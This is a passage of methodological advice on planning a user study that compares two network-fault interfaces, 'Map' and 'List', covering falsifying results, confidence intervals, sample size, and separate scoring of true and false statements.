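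The clearest result against Map would be a score significantly lower than List's. The team should also register a second result that would count against Map, a 95% confidence interval for its lead over List that lies entirely below 1.5 statements. Map might then still be slightly better than List, but by less than the team's own standard requires.

With 48 people, the interval would reach about 0.9 statements either side of the observed difference, so an observed lead of 0.6 or less would count against Map. If the two interfaces are really equal, the study has about a 93% chance of producing such a result. This result would not show that they are equivalent. Showing that the difference is within 0.2 standard deviations either way would take 215 people, according to Brysbaert.

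The team should also report scores on true and false statements separately. If people using Map recognise one more real fault but also accept one more false statement, their total score is unchanged, and Map may only have made them more inclined to suspect a problem.

If participants prefer Map but identify no more faults when using it, the team can say that people like Map, but not that it helps them find what is wrong with a network.
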